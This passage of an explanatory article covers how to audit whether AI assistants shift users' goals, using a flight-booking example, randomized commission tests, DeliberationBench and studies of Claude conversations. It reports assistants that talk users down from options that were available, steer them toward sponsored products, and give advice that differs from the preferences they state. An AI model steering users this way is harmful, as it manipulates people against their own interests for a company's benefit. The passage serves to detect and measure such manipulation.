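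Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective avoids all of these problems, but they are cautiously optimistic because people can help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. A developer could similarly aim for trade-offs that most users would find acceptable, and would then need to check how the assistant affects users' goals in practice.

### Auditing goal changes

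An auditor who compares initial and final goals across many conversations can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. In the flight example, the audit would find:

| What the auditor measures | Searches first | Talks users down first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who change their goal | 42% | 70% |
| Changes that go from a nonstop to one stop | 100% | 100% |
| Changes made when a nonstop was available | 0% | 40% |

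The first number, 42%, is hard to interpret without a comparison, since it could look alarming but is entirely legitimate here. The direction is the same for both assistants, and only availability clearly separates them. An auditor can check on a sample whether users could have had what they first wanted. If 300 users changed their goal and none could have had their original choice, the true rate of unnecessary changes is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

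To measure direction, the auditor has to compare goals user by user, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. Direction is more informative when chance decides which option benefits the company. The eBook study picked its sponsored books at random, so they were no better on average than the others, and any extra demand for them had to come from how the system presented them. A company could run the same test on its own assistant by randomly varying which products earn a commission. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests also comparing people who start with similar goals but see different sequences of proposals. If they end up with different goals, the sequence may have shaped those goals. The paper warns that ordinary changes of mind can look much the same, so an auditor should assign the sequences at random.

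Asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for these tests. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But it suggested an average of £36.7 to participants, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. An auditor relying on the direct answers would have expected the model to push people towards much larger donations.

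*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as a standard for which changes in political views are legitimate. In these polls, a random sample of citizens study balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and the organizers record their views before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals from earlier polls and the rest about travel. The views of those who discussed policy tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while those of the travel group did not. However, opinions moved closer together in the polls but spread slightly further apart after the policy conversations.

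Hewitt and colleagues advise against using this comparison as a training target, because an assistant might produce the same shifts by different means. An average can also look right when many individual changes are wrong. No such standard exists for flights or shoes, though a company could build one by recording how people's choices change after they read independent product reviews.

Real conversations are harder to audit because transcripts rarely contain a separate record of the initial goal or of what was available. In a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of them and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say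 so. Users who were steered and are happy with the result would also leave no sign of it.

Preferences can also change too slowly to notice within one conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, some of them about assigned personal topics. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a person or both. Their preferences shifted even when they hadn't chosen the AI support. An auditor who compared only the start and end of each conversation could miss such a shift, because each conversation would start with preferences that earlier ones had already changed.
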